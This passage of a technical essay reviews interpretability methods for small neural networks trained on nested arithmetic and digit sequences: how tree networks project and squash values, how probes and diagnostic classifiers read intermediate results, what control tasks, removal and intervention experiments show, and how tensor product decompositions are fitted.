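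The numeral 5 and the phrase (2 + 3) have to land on the same line and at nearly the same point on it. If the phrases were spaced differently from the numerals, or shifted along the line, a plot might look just as good while the arithmetic went wrong. The network's high accuracy on nested expressions makes a large mismatch unlikely, though the plots alone don't rule it out.

In the hand-built network, it is possible to say exactly what the condition requires of the weights. A phrase with the value 5 is close to (0.05, 1) if it ends in an addition and close to (1, 0.05) if it ends in a subtraction. WL has to send both to the same point, and this must hold for every other value too. It does so only if its two columns are equal. WR must have equal columns for the same reason. Each matrix then responds only to the total of the two coordinates and ignores how that total divides between them. (In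 the versions with a reversed sign, the columns may be opposite instead of equal.)

This would also account for the disorder among the numerals. In the hand-built network, each numeral's coordinates sum to between 0.9 and 1.1, so the vectors all lie close to one diagonal line. Their positions along that line don't affect the answer, so nothing in training would sort them. The trained network's numerals look much like this. If its solution is the same, the numerals are ordered by value across the diagonal, where they vary so little that the order is hard to see without the projection.

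Recursion also explains the right angle. For the exact solution to work at every level, sums and differences have to come out on the same scale, which makes the two lines perpendicular. Other angles would work for a single operation. If the left values lay along (2, 1) and the right values along (2, -1), the horizontal coordinate would be twice the sum and the vertical coordinate would be the difference, and a classifier at the top could allow for the factor of two. But with equal columns, an inner sum would enter the next operation at double its value, while an inner difference would enter at its true value. Making the columns unequal could correct the scale, but then the flattened coordinates, which are about 1 in both cases, would no longer contribute equally.

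### How errors build up

Veldhoen and colleagues noted that noise may accumulate as the tree gets deeper. The hand-built network shows how this can happen and why depth is only part of the explanation.

The error depends on the scale a (0.01 in the example), the strength k of the push, and the result r of the operation. As long as ar is small, the curve of tanh lowers the result by about a²r³/3, and incomplete flattening causes an error of about 2e^(-4k)/a. The flattening error is nearly the same at every operation, but the error from the curve grows with the cube of the result, so it is about sixty times as large for (10 + 10) as for (2 + 3). A result of 90, the largest in L9, would read as only about 72. A smaller scale would reduce the error from the curve, but the operator would then have to push harder to keep the flattening error down.

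Each error passes up the tree with the expression that contains it and, like a numeral, changes sign whenever it is on the right of a minus. This explains the large difference between the two rows of nine 1s in the table. In the expression nested to the left, all eight errors have the same sign and add up. In the one nested to the right, each minus flips the sign of the errors from below, so they cancel almost completely in pairs.

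The trained tree network does worse on deep expressions than on shallow ones of the same length, whichever way they nest. A fixed error at each operation would not explain this, because every L9 expression has eight operations however it is bracketed. The curve of tanh could be responsible. In a fully nested L9 expression, the intermediate results cover two numerals, then three, and so on up to nine, while a balanced expression combines mostly short pieces. Results that cover more numerals tend to be further from zero, where the curve causes more error. Small errors in the scale could also be responsible, since they multiply from one level to the next.

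Training can easily correct some of these errors. Raising b slightly would compensate for most of the incomplete flattening, because the shortfall hardly varies. The read-out network that Hupkes and colleagues trained on top of the tree network could also learn to undo the curve, but only for the final vector, not for inner results that have already gone into larger ones. The published plots don't show which source of error matters most in the trained network.

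### From plots to measurements

Hupkes and colleagues concluded that they had "a complete picture of the compositional semantics" the network had learned. This is justified in one sense, because the explanation accounts for each of the function's fourteen numbers as part of a projection or the bias, leaving none that could implement some other mechanism.

The evidence, however, consists mainly of plots of one two-dimensional network. The two lines are "almost orthogonal", the operators are "roughly opposite", and the sums land "close to" an axis. None of these descriptions comes with a number, and small deviations can matter. If the line for right-hand values in the hand-built network were 3 degrees off, the error would be hard to see in a plot. Yet even with the constants adjusted, the network would give the right-hand number about 5 percent too much weight in an addition and about 5 percent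 too little in a subtraction. In a fully right-nested L9 expression with only pluses, the last numeral passes through eight additions, so its weight would be nearly 50 percent too high.

The angle between the two lines is easy to calculate from the projections. It would also help to know how much of the variance in the projected positions the value explains. This calculation should pool numerals, sums and differences, because recursion requires them all to share one scale. If the value explains nearly all the variance within each group but much less in the pooled data, the groups are on different scales or out of line with each other. Another check uses only the weights. The closer the columns of WL and of WR are to being equal, up to sign, the closer the network is to the exact solution.

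*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) uses a similar quantitative test on other networks to check whether vectors for similar quantities lie closer together. It correlates the distances between vectors with the differences between the numerals they should represent and, as a control, with the differences between numerals in a different position. In two models, the correlations were 0.440 and 0.436 for the matching numerals and about 0.09 for the control numerals.

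The tree network has a natural control for such a test. If the explanation is right, distances between the vectors of additions should follow differences in v + w and be unrelated to differences in v - w, and the reverse should hold for subtractions. Vectors that still encoded both operands would fail this test, even if a probe could read the correct answer from them.

A more demanding test would be to predict the network's mistakes. An investigator could estimate the scale, the angle and the strength of the push from the weights, calculate the error they imply for each expression, and compare it with the error the network makes. Agreement at every depth would show that the explanation covers the imperfect solution in the weights as well as the ideal one it resembles. Intervening on one coordinate at a time could test the claim that the flattened coordinate has no influence on the answer.

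### More dimensions and gates

A network with more dimensions still projects, sums and squashes, but a two-dimensional plot shows only a small part of what happens in these steps. Hupkes and colleagues found the method increasingly impractical as the number of dimensions grows. The values might occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line, and the operators might flatten some coordinates fully and others only in part. Angles and explained variance are still well defined. New axes can make the plots clearer, but tanh acts on the network's own coordinates, so its effect along any other axes is no longer a simple flattening.

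Gates are a bigger obstacle. The Tree-LSTM, a tree network with the gates and memory of an LSTM, computes each gate from a weighted sum of the operator's vector and the children's hidden states. Project and sum therefore survive inside every gate. But the network then combines the children's memories as

c = i ⊙ u + fL ⊙ cL + fR ⊙ cR

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Here cL and cR are the memories of the two children, u is new content, and i, fL and fR are gates. An output gate then multiplies tanh(c) to give the hidden state. Every gate depends on the operator and on both children, so how much of the left part gets through can depend on the right part. There is no longer a single line on which left-hand values always land. A gate also can't turn 3 into -3, since multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 never reverses a sign. Subtraction has to make use of the new content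 in u, or of some other arrangement that the simple network didn't need.

Wider networks may also store more than the value of each part. Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, trained 150-dimensional Tree-LSTMs on a modified version of the arithmetic data of Hupkes and colleagues. A 0 in the right half of the tree took the value of the leftmost numeral in the whole expression, while a 0 in the left half kept its usual value. In (4 + (3 - 0)), for example, the 0 counts as 4, and the answer is 3 instead of 7. A network can't compute (3 - 0) from the bracket alone, so it has to keep the information that the bracket contains a zero until it combines the bracket with the 4.

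About 12 percent of the training expressions were exceptions of this kind. Early in training, the networks treated every 0 as an ordinary zero, but later they came close to the correct answers on the exceptions too. Dankers and Titov concluded that tree networks can follow the tree and still carry the identities of individual numerals upwards, not just the result of each bracket.

The networks would not have needed a full list of the numerals for this. Four quantities per node would be enough: the value with all zeros counted as 0, the net number of zeros in the whole part, the net number of zeros in its right half, and the leftmost numeral. That is still three more than ordinary arithmetic requires, so the experiment doesn't show that a wide network trained on that task would store the extra quantities.

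Dankers and Titov then restricted how much information could pass from node to node by penalising information directly, switching off units at random during training, or reducing the number of hidden units. All three hurt the exceptions far more than the ordinary expressions. The network of Hupkes and colleagues was an extreme case, with only two dimensions, one of which the squash step flattens. This restriction probably made the tidy solution more likely as well as easier to see. It is unknown how often wider networks find the same solution, and the clean result in two dimensions is weak evidence about them.

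Dankers and Titov reused the arithmetic data but not the three-step analysis. The analysis has seen limited use, probably in part because researchers had largely moved on to networks that need no parse tree and can therefore learn from much larger datasets, as Repplinger and colleagues reported in 2018. When Hupkes returned to the arithmetic language in her doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), her chapter on it covered recurrent networks and how to study them with diagnostic classifiers.

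## Reading intermediate results from a sequential network

To find out which procedure their best GRU follows, Hupkes and colleagues wrote out the recursive and cumulative strategies and worked out which numbers each strategy keeps in memory after every symbol. They then checked which of those numbers they could recover from the GRU's hidden states.

### The recursive and cumulative strategies

Both strategies read one symbol at a time and need a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first.

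The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. It keeps a current result and a current operator, which start at 0 and plus, and it has four rules:

- At an opening bracket, put the current result and operator on the stack and start again from 0 and plus.
- At an operator, make it the current operator.
- At a numeral, add it to the current result or subtract it, depending on the current operator.
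- At a closing bracket, take the last result and operator off the stack, and add the value of the bracket to that earlier result or subtract it.

The cumulative strategy, which Veldhoen and colleagues originally called the incremental strategy, keeps one running total for the whole expression. It starts with a total of 0 and a plus sign:

- At an opening bracket, put a copy of the current sign on the stack.
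- At a plus, do nothing. At a minus, reverse the current sign.
- At a numeral, add it to the total or subtract it, depending on the current sign.
- At a closing bracket, take the last sign off the stack and make it the current sign.

The table traces both strategies on (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)). Each stack is listed from oldest item to newest, and "8 -" means a stored result of 8 with a minus.

| Symbol | Recursive result | Recursive stack | Running total | Current sign | Cumulative stack |
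|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 + | 0 | + | + |
| 8 | 8 | 0 + | 8 | + | + |
| - | 8 | 0 + | 8 | - | + |
| ( | 0 | 0 +, 8 - | 8 | - | +, - |
| ( | 0 | 0 +, 8 -, 0 + | 8 | - | +, -, - |
| 5 | 5 | 0 +, 8 -, 0 + | 3 | - | +, -, - |
| - | 5 | 0 +, 8 -, 0 + | 3 | + | +, -, - |
| 7 | -2 | 0 +, 8 -, 0 + | 10 | + | +, -, - |
| ) | -2 | 0 +, 8 - | 10 | - | +, - |
| - | -2 | 0 +, 8 - | 10 | + | +, - |
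| 2 | -4 | 0 +, 8 - | 12 | + | +, - |
| ) | 12 | 0 + | 12 | - | + |
| ) | 12 | empty | 12 | + | empty |

After the 7, the recursive result is (5 - 7) = -2, while the running total is 8 - 5 + 7 = 10. Both strategies end at 12. At the deepest point, each stack has three items, but every item on the recursive stack includes a number, while the cumulative stack contains only signs. Hupkes and colleagues pointed out that a network with limited or noisy memory should therefore have different difficulties depending on which strategy it uses.

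In expressions that nest only to the left, such as ((5 - 7) - 2), the recursive result and the running total are the same after every symbol, so these expressions can't be used to distinguish the two strategies. The results differ only inside a bracket that comes after an operator, where the recursive strategy starts again from 0.

### From plots to diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activations of the GRU's 15 hidden units as it read an expression. Karpathy and colleagues had used such plots in 2015 to find units that track quotation marks in text. In the GRU, two units changed sharply whenever the current sign of the cumulative strategy went from plus to minus, although one of them had hardly any direct effect on the output. Another unit may have tracked the scope of a minus, which is the part of the expression the minus applies to.

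They also measured how often each gate was almost fully open or closed. The GRU updates its hidden state as

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 - zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ

where h̃ₜ is new content and zₜ is the update gate. A unit whose gate is close to 1 keeps its old value. Some units did this much of the time, which suggests that they serve as memory, but the measurement doesn't show what they remember. Plots of single units also miss information that is spread over several units, and nobody can inspect thousands of expressions by eye.

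Diagnostic classifiers address both problems. The investigator first uses a strategy to work out a target for every time step. For the running total in the table, the targets are 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 3, 3, 10, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 12. The trained network then reads many expressions with its weights frozen, and the investigator records its hidden state after each symbol. Next comes a small model that predicts the target from the hidden state:

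v̂ₜ = w · hₜ + c

For the GRU, this readout has 15 weights in w and one constant c, all of which stay the same at every step. A similar linear classifier predicts whether the current sign is plus or minus.

The readout then has to work on new expressions, preferably including lengths that weren't used to fit it. Otherwise it may only have picked up regularities of familiar lengths. Finally, the investigator compares the whole series of predictions for an expression (its trajectory) with the series of targets to see where in the expression the predictions go wrong, which an average error wouldn't show.

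Hupkes and colleagues kept the readout linear so that it would recover what is in the hidden state without doing the arithmetic itself. If the hidden state were just a list of the symbols so far, a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to evaluate that list and recover the running total, the recursive result or anything else that depends on the symbols. A linear probe couldn't, because it computes a weighted sum of the list, and the effect of each numeral depends on minuses elsewhere in the expression. The network's own output layer is also linear, so the final answer must be available to a weighted sum at the last step. A successful readout at the last symbol is therefore uninformative, and the evidence has to come from earlier steps.

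For gates, however, a linear readout could miss useful information, because the network uses a gate's value only after a multiplication and a nonlinear function. Hupkes and colleagues suggested using a more complex classifier for gates, despite the risk of picking up features the network doesn't use.

In her 2020 thesis, Hupkes trained classifiers on the gates of the best GRU. The classifiers predicted the running total very poorly, but did better at predicting whether the current symbol was within the scope of a minus and how many brackets had to close before that scope ended. This makes sense if gates control how the network updates its state, because the update depends on the surrounding minuses but not on the size of the total.

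### What the classifiers found in the GRU

Across 5,000 expressions from L9, the correlation between predicted and target trajectories was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance each prediction explains, about 90 percent and 27 percent. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU was unlikely to be following a fully recursive strategy that keeps a stack of partial results.

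The two target series share many values, including five of the 13 in the table, so a network that only kept a running total would still produce some correlation with the recursive result. The GRU's correlation of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that it is partly recursive.

The classifier for the current sign was right 98 to 100 percent of the time on expressions up to L5 and 93 percent on L9. Plus is the more common sign, and if both operators are equally common, always answering plus would be right about 80 percent of the time on L2 and about 60 percent on L9. The classifier clearly beats this baseline on long expressions, but it still gets the sign wrong at about two of the 33 steps in a typical L9 expression.

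The trajectories also differed in shape from the targets. The running total should change only at numerals, but the predictions changed smoothly at every symbol, including brackets and operators. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a sign that the GRU integrates information more gradually than the symbolic strategy does. The update equation makes this plausible, since a partly open gate moves a unit only part of the way towards its new value. However, the readout may also be imperfect. If its weights pick up some of the activity that represents brackets and operators, the predicted total will change even when the GRU's own total doesn't.

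Another limitation is that the readout uses the same weights at every step, which assumes that the network always represents the value in the same way. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) found that this can be false for an LSTM language model, which must store whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. They trained a separate classifier at each time step and tested it at all the others. Classifiers from the middle of the sentence worked on one another's states, but the classifier trained at the subject worked poorly later on. The LSTM seemed to encode singular or plural one way at the subject and another way as it carried the information forward.

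If a GRU represented the recursive result differently at each depth of nesting, a single readout could miss it. Training a separate readout for each depth would make the comparison fairer to the recursive strategy.

### Why right-nested expressions fit less well

The cumulative readouts worked very well on fully left-nested expressions and poorly on fully right-nested ones. Veldhoen and colleagues (2016) called this pattern consistent with the difficulty of using a large stack, because a network can process left-nested expressions "strictly locally". Hupkes and colleagues (2018) called the same pattern inconsistent with the cumulative strategy, because only left-nested expressions need the stored signs. Running the procedure on short examples shows how both descriptions can be right.

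In (((9 - 4) - 3) - 1), the three opening brackets put three plus signs on the stack. The first closing bracket restores a plus, the next minus reverses it, and the strategy subtracts 3. The same happens with the second closing bracket and the 1. The last closing bracket also restores a plus, but no numeral follows it. In a left-nested L9 expression, seven of the eight stored signs affect a later numeral.

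In (9 - (4 - (3 - 1))), the strategy stores a plus, a minus and another plus. It retrieves them only after the last numeral, when the total is already 7. None of the eight stored signs in a right-nested L9 expression affects the answer.

These examples support the 2018 description, but in a left-nested expression the strategy retrieves only plus signs. A network could therefore get the same result without a stack by giving each numeral the sign of the operator just before it, which is the local processing that Veldhoen and colleagues had in mind.

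Right-nested expressions need a different kind of memory. The sign of a numeral depends on whether the number of minuses so far is odd or even, so the network has to update the current sign throughout the expression. If it misses one reversal, every later numeral gets the wrong sign, whereas in a left-nested expression the next closing bracket would correct the mistake. The network also has to store earlier signs in case a bracket closes before the end of the expression. The asymmetry is compatible with a rough version of the cumulative strategy, provided that returning to plus is easy and keeping track of changing signs is hard.

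Hupkes tested a refinement along these lines in her thesis. She proposed that the networks start using a stack only when a bracket follows a minus. The stack would stay empty in left-nested expressions, where all the brackets open before the first operator. This strategy requires a network to track whether it is inside the scope of a minus and how many brackets must close before that scope ends. Diagnostic classifiers predicted both with high accuracy from the hidden states of GRUs and LSTMs, and she concluded that the networks had learned this shortcut.

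The evidence isn't decisive, because scope and sign are closely related. The sign is always plus outside the scope of any minus and always minus inside the scope of exactly one, so the two variables give different information only when one minus is within the scope of another. Right-nested expressions would provide a more direct test. If the difficulty is storing brackets after a minus, a single minus at the start should be enough to cause errors, whereas if it is reversing the sign, errors should increase with the number of minuses.

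Hupkes also examined which hidden units encoded the scope. The classifier gave large weights to several units, which suggested that the information was spread out. But in both the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single unit predicted the scope almost perfectly when she set all the other weights to zero. Large weights in a probe are therefore a poor guide to which units are needed to represent a variable. The unit's accuracy alone also does not show that the rest of the network relies on it.

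### What high probe accuracy can establish

A probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading out what the hidden state encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by probing ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. Their control task gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

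A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The more flexible probe gained almost nothing in accuracy on parts of speech but was much better at memorizing arbitrary tags. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by just 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, was the most popular way to limit probes' complexity, but it did not reliably help.

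Control tasks can also change how researchers compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes can memorize more easily from the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

Selectivity can also be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe, since a representation that makes individual words easy to identify can also make random tags easy to learn. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although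 the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes evaluating a probe by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measures the effort the probe needs as well as its final accuracy. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, the probe learns them from few examples and the message is short. The message is long when the probe has to memorize the labels, even if its final accuracy is high. The paper applies this measure to a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and argues that description length doesn't require the tuning that accuracy-based probes need.

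Memorization is probably a minor concern for the arithmetic GRU. The language has 25 words, and a linear readout with sixteen adjustable numbers could only roughly match a random value for each. A bigger concern is that the running total may be correlated with something else, such as position in the expression. For example, totals always start at 0 and tend to spread out as more numerals come in.

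Two studies from 2026 use controls that suit this problem better. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes on networks that must track a changing state in tasks such as parity (whether a running count is odd or even) and nested brackets. It trains control probes on complete series of correct values from other sequences, which change realistically over time but are unrelated to the input. Across ten reshufflings and three model seeds, average control accuracy stayed at the level expected from position alone, about 50 percent for parity and 24 percent for brackets. The real probes were at or near 100 percent on both. On a harder task that combines rearrangements of three objects, the lowest accuracy for the real probes was 94 percent, against about 18 percent for the control. Hupkes and colleagues' study would benefit from the same control, with running totals swapped between expressions of the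 same length.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Patching recovers the answer more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state is. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis outperformed this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

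These controls strengthen the evidence that the hidden states encode a variable, but they can't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents high selectivity as evidence that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. A network can encode a property as a by-product of computing something else, without using it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

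### Removing or changing the information

Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe has found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final vectors, then projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers trained on what remained, until no linear classifier could beat always guessing the most common label by more than about one point. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

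Removing directions can damage a model regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction with random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
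| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes found the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than chance, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Parts of speech were about as easy to decode, yet removing them made the predictions much worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

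The result for grammatical relations is less clear. Removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored word prediction for the other properties, but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other useful information too.

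The result for phrase boundaries also needs a qualification, because Elazar and colleagues removed the information at the last layer, and BERT may already have used it in earlier ones. When they repeated the experiment with the words masked, as they are during BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. A failed removal test therefore applies only to the point in the computation and the kind of input tested.

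Repeating the removal is important because a network may store the same variable in several directions. If an experimenter removes only one and the output doesn't change, the network may be using another copy. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether the variable is necessary. Training a new probe after each removal shows whether a linear classifier can still decode the variable, but a linear classifier can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. In one of the paper's comparisons, however, a nonlinear probe recovered nothing more from the models where the linear probe had found little.

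Giulianelli and colleagues changed the information instead of removing it. Their LSTM often chose the wrong verb form when another noun came between the subject and the verb. The classifiers showed that the LSTM had often encoded the subject's number badly as soon as it read the subject. The researchers therefore paused the LSTM after the subject, calculated how to change its hidden state and memory to bring the classifier's prediction closer to the correct number, and made a small change in that direction. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

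This raised its accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on grammatical nonsense. The effect persisted as the LSTM processed later words and also appeared in gates that the researchers hadn't changed directly. The higher scores suggest that the LSTM uses the directions the classifier had found, but they don't mean it had become better at grammar, because the intervention relied on the correct answer. A change of the same size in a random direction would be a useful comparison. About two thirds of the original errors on ordinary sentences remained, so correcting the number at the subject was often not enough.

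The same method could test the arithmetic GRU, where the two strategies predict opposite effects. After the 7 in (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)), an experimenter could change the hidden state until the readout for the running total rises from 10 to 11. If the GRU uses this total, its answer should rise from 12 to 13. Raising the recursive result from -2 to -1 should instead lower the answer to 11, because the expression subtracts that bracket from 8. If neither change affected the answer, the GRU would not be using the values the readouts decode, at least in the directions changed. Interchange interventions, which swap values between two runs, are a related test.

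Removing whole units can reveal memory that a simple readout might miss. In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained networks on artificial sentences in which several nouns come first and their verbs follow in reverse order. When they switched off the units of one LSTM one at a time, removing unit 23 brought accuracy close to chance on several of the outer verbs with singular nouns. No single unit was that important for the innermost verb.

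Unit 23 encoded the grammatical number of up to three nouns at once. Just before each verb, its activation differed most between singular and plural for that verb's noun, and differed less for nouns whose verbs came later. Lakretz and colleagues suggested that a pattern like this could work as a stack. A single linear readout would have difficulty decoding it, because the same change in activation can correspond to different nouns at different times. The LSTM could track only a limited number of nouns, and it didn't generalise reliably to sentences nested more deeply than those in its training data.

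## Replacing the encoder with a fitted symbolic one

A diagnostic classifier reads one variable at a time from a hidden state. A more ambitious approach is to write an equation for the entire hidden state, replace the part of the network that produced it with that equation, and see whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers. This suits networks with an encoder, which turns the input into a vector called the encoding, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector. The equation has to represent a structured list of symbols as a vector, usually with the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990.

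### Binding symbols to positions

A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of symbols (fillers), each in a position (role). In [5, 2, 4], the fillers are the three digits and the roles could be first, second and third. Every filler and every role has its own vector. For example:

- The digit 5 is (2, 1), the digit 2 is (1, -1) and the digit 4 is (0, 3).
- First is (1, 0, 0), second is (0, 1, 0) and third is (1, 1, 1).

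The outer product binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. Here the result is a two-by-three grid for each digit, and the sum of the three grids represents the sequence.

| Binding | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 as first | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 as second | 0, 1, 0 | 0, -1, 0 |
| 4 as third | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Sum | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 3 |

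The sequence [4, 2, 5] gives a different grid, with 2, 3, 2 in the top row and 4, 0, 1 in the bottom row. Simply adding the three digit vectors would give (3, 3) for both.

We can also recover the digits from the sum. To find the first digit, we multiply each row of the sum by (1, 0, -1) entry by entry and add up the results. The top row gives 2 and the bottom row gives 4 - 3 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for 5. This works because (1, 0, -1) gives 1 when multiplied this way by the vector for "first" and 0 when multiplied by the other two role vectors. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

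This format is restrictive. Each digit adds its own term, so changing the first digit from 5 to 4 must shift the sum by the same amount whatever the other digits are. Backpropagation doesn't force a network to encode sequences this way, so it is informative if its encodings fit.

### The decomposition network and substitution accuracy

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested for this format with what they called a tensor product decomposition network. The procedure has four steps:

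1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every symbol in every input.
2. Run the trained network on many inputs and record its encodings.
3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear map M so that M · flatten(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) is as close as possible to each recorded encoding. Here ⊗ is the outer product, and "flatten" lays the rows of the grid end to end.
4. Feed the fitted vectors to the original decoder, with no further training of either part, and count how often the output is correct. This is the substitution accuracy.

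The linear map is essential. On a network trained to reverse sequences, a fitted encoder with ten-dimensional fillers and six-dimensional roles reached a substitution accuracy of 0.99 with the map and 0.0002 without it. The network's encodings therefore match a tensor product representation only after a change of coordinates, so inspecting individual units would not reveal the structure.

Substitution accuracy and closeness of fit are different measures. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted such encoders to several kinds of recurrent network that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. The encoders explained about 94 percent of the variance in the encodings, but their substitution accuracy averaged 99.97 percent, so the remaining variance evidently made almost no difference to the decoders.

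### What the digit networks encode

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to reproduce sequences of one to six digits. They used GRUs in three arrangements: left to right, bidirectional (one GRU in each direction), and tree-based. They built the trees with a fixed rule that repeatedly joins a small digit to its right-hand neighbour. They trained each arrangement with five random seeds and tried six role schemes, shown here for [5, 2, 4].

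| Role scheme | 5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | First | Second | Third |
| Right-to-left | Third from last | Second from last | Last |
| Bidirectional | First and third from last | Second and second from last | Third and last |
| Neighbours | Between the start and 2 | Between 5 and 4 | Between 2 and the end |
| Tree position | Left branch | Right branch, then left | Right branch, then right |
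| Bag of words | Present | Present | Present |

The next table gives average substitution accuracies for five combinations of encoder and decoder. The second column is the accuracy of the intact network.

| Encoder and decoder | Intact | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, left-to-right | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.112 | 0.992 | 0.279 | 0.246 | 0.001 |
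| Bidirectional, bidirectional | 0.834 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.006 |
| Tree, tree | 0.989 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.958 | 0.009 |
| Tree, left-to-right | 0.981 | 0.708 | 0.330 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.529 | 0.007 |
| Left-to-right, tree | 0.979 | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 0.009 |

When both parts are tree-based, only tree positions fit. Bidirectional roles fit the left-to-right network best, but this doesn't mean the network counts from both ends. Bidirectional roles include the left-to-right ones, so they would fit a purely left-to-right code equally well. That doesn't explain why they fit better, scoring 0.99 against 0.87 for left-to-right roles. A digit's position from both ends is equivalent to its position from the left plus the number of digits after it. A GRU updates its state once for each later digit, so the trace a digit leaves in that state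 may well depend on how many updates have followed.

No scheme fits the bidirectional network. McCoy and colleagues suggested that it might use roles they hadn't tried, some other format, or no consistent format, which would help explain its lower accuracy on the task. A bidirectional encoder with a left-to-right decoder reached 0.921 on bidirectional roles, so the encoder alone doesn't explain the poor fit.

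The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to recursive networks. When the tree encoder was trained with a left-to-right decoder, its encodings fit left-to-right roles better than tree positions. An encoder that never received a tree produced encodings that fit tree positions when it was trained with a tree decoder. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the decoder largely determines the roles, because the encoder learns to produce the encodings the decoder requires.

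The training task also affects which roles fit. For left-to-right networks trained to reverse sequences, right-to-left roles scored 0.986 and left-to-right roles scored 0.062. For sorting digits, where input order is irrelevant, a bag of words scored 0.892, almost as high as any other scheme. Tree positions fit even the fully tree-based network much less well on reversal (0.612) than on copying, although it reverses 96 percent of sequences correctly.

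### Sentence encoders that hardly need their trees

McCoy and colleagues then fitted the same kind of equation to four published sentence encoders: InferSent and Skip-thought, which read words in sequence, and SPINN and the Stanford sentiment model, which are tree-based. These encoders have no decoder that rebuilds the sentence, so they trained a classifier on each encoder's real vectors, froze the classifier, and gave it the fitted vectors in place of the real ones.

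| Encoder | Task | Real vectors | Tree positions | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford sentiment model | Film reviews, two classes | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| SPINN | Film reviews, two classes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| InferSent | Film reviews, two classes | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SPINN | Entailment | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| InferSent | Entailment | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

On tasks other than entailment, a bag of words did about as well as any structured scheme. None of the schemes fit Skip-thought well. On film reviews, its classifier was right 81 percent of the time with the real vectors and at most 61 percent with the fitted ones.

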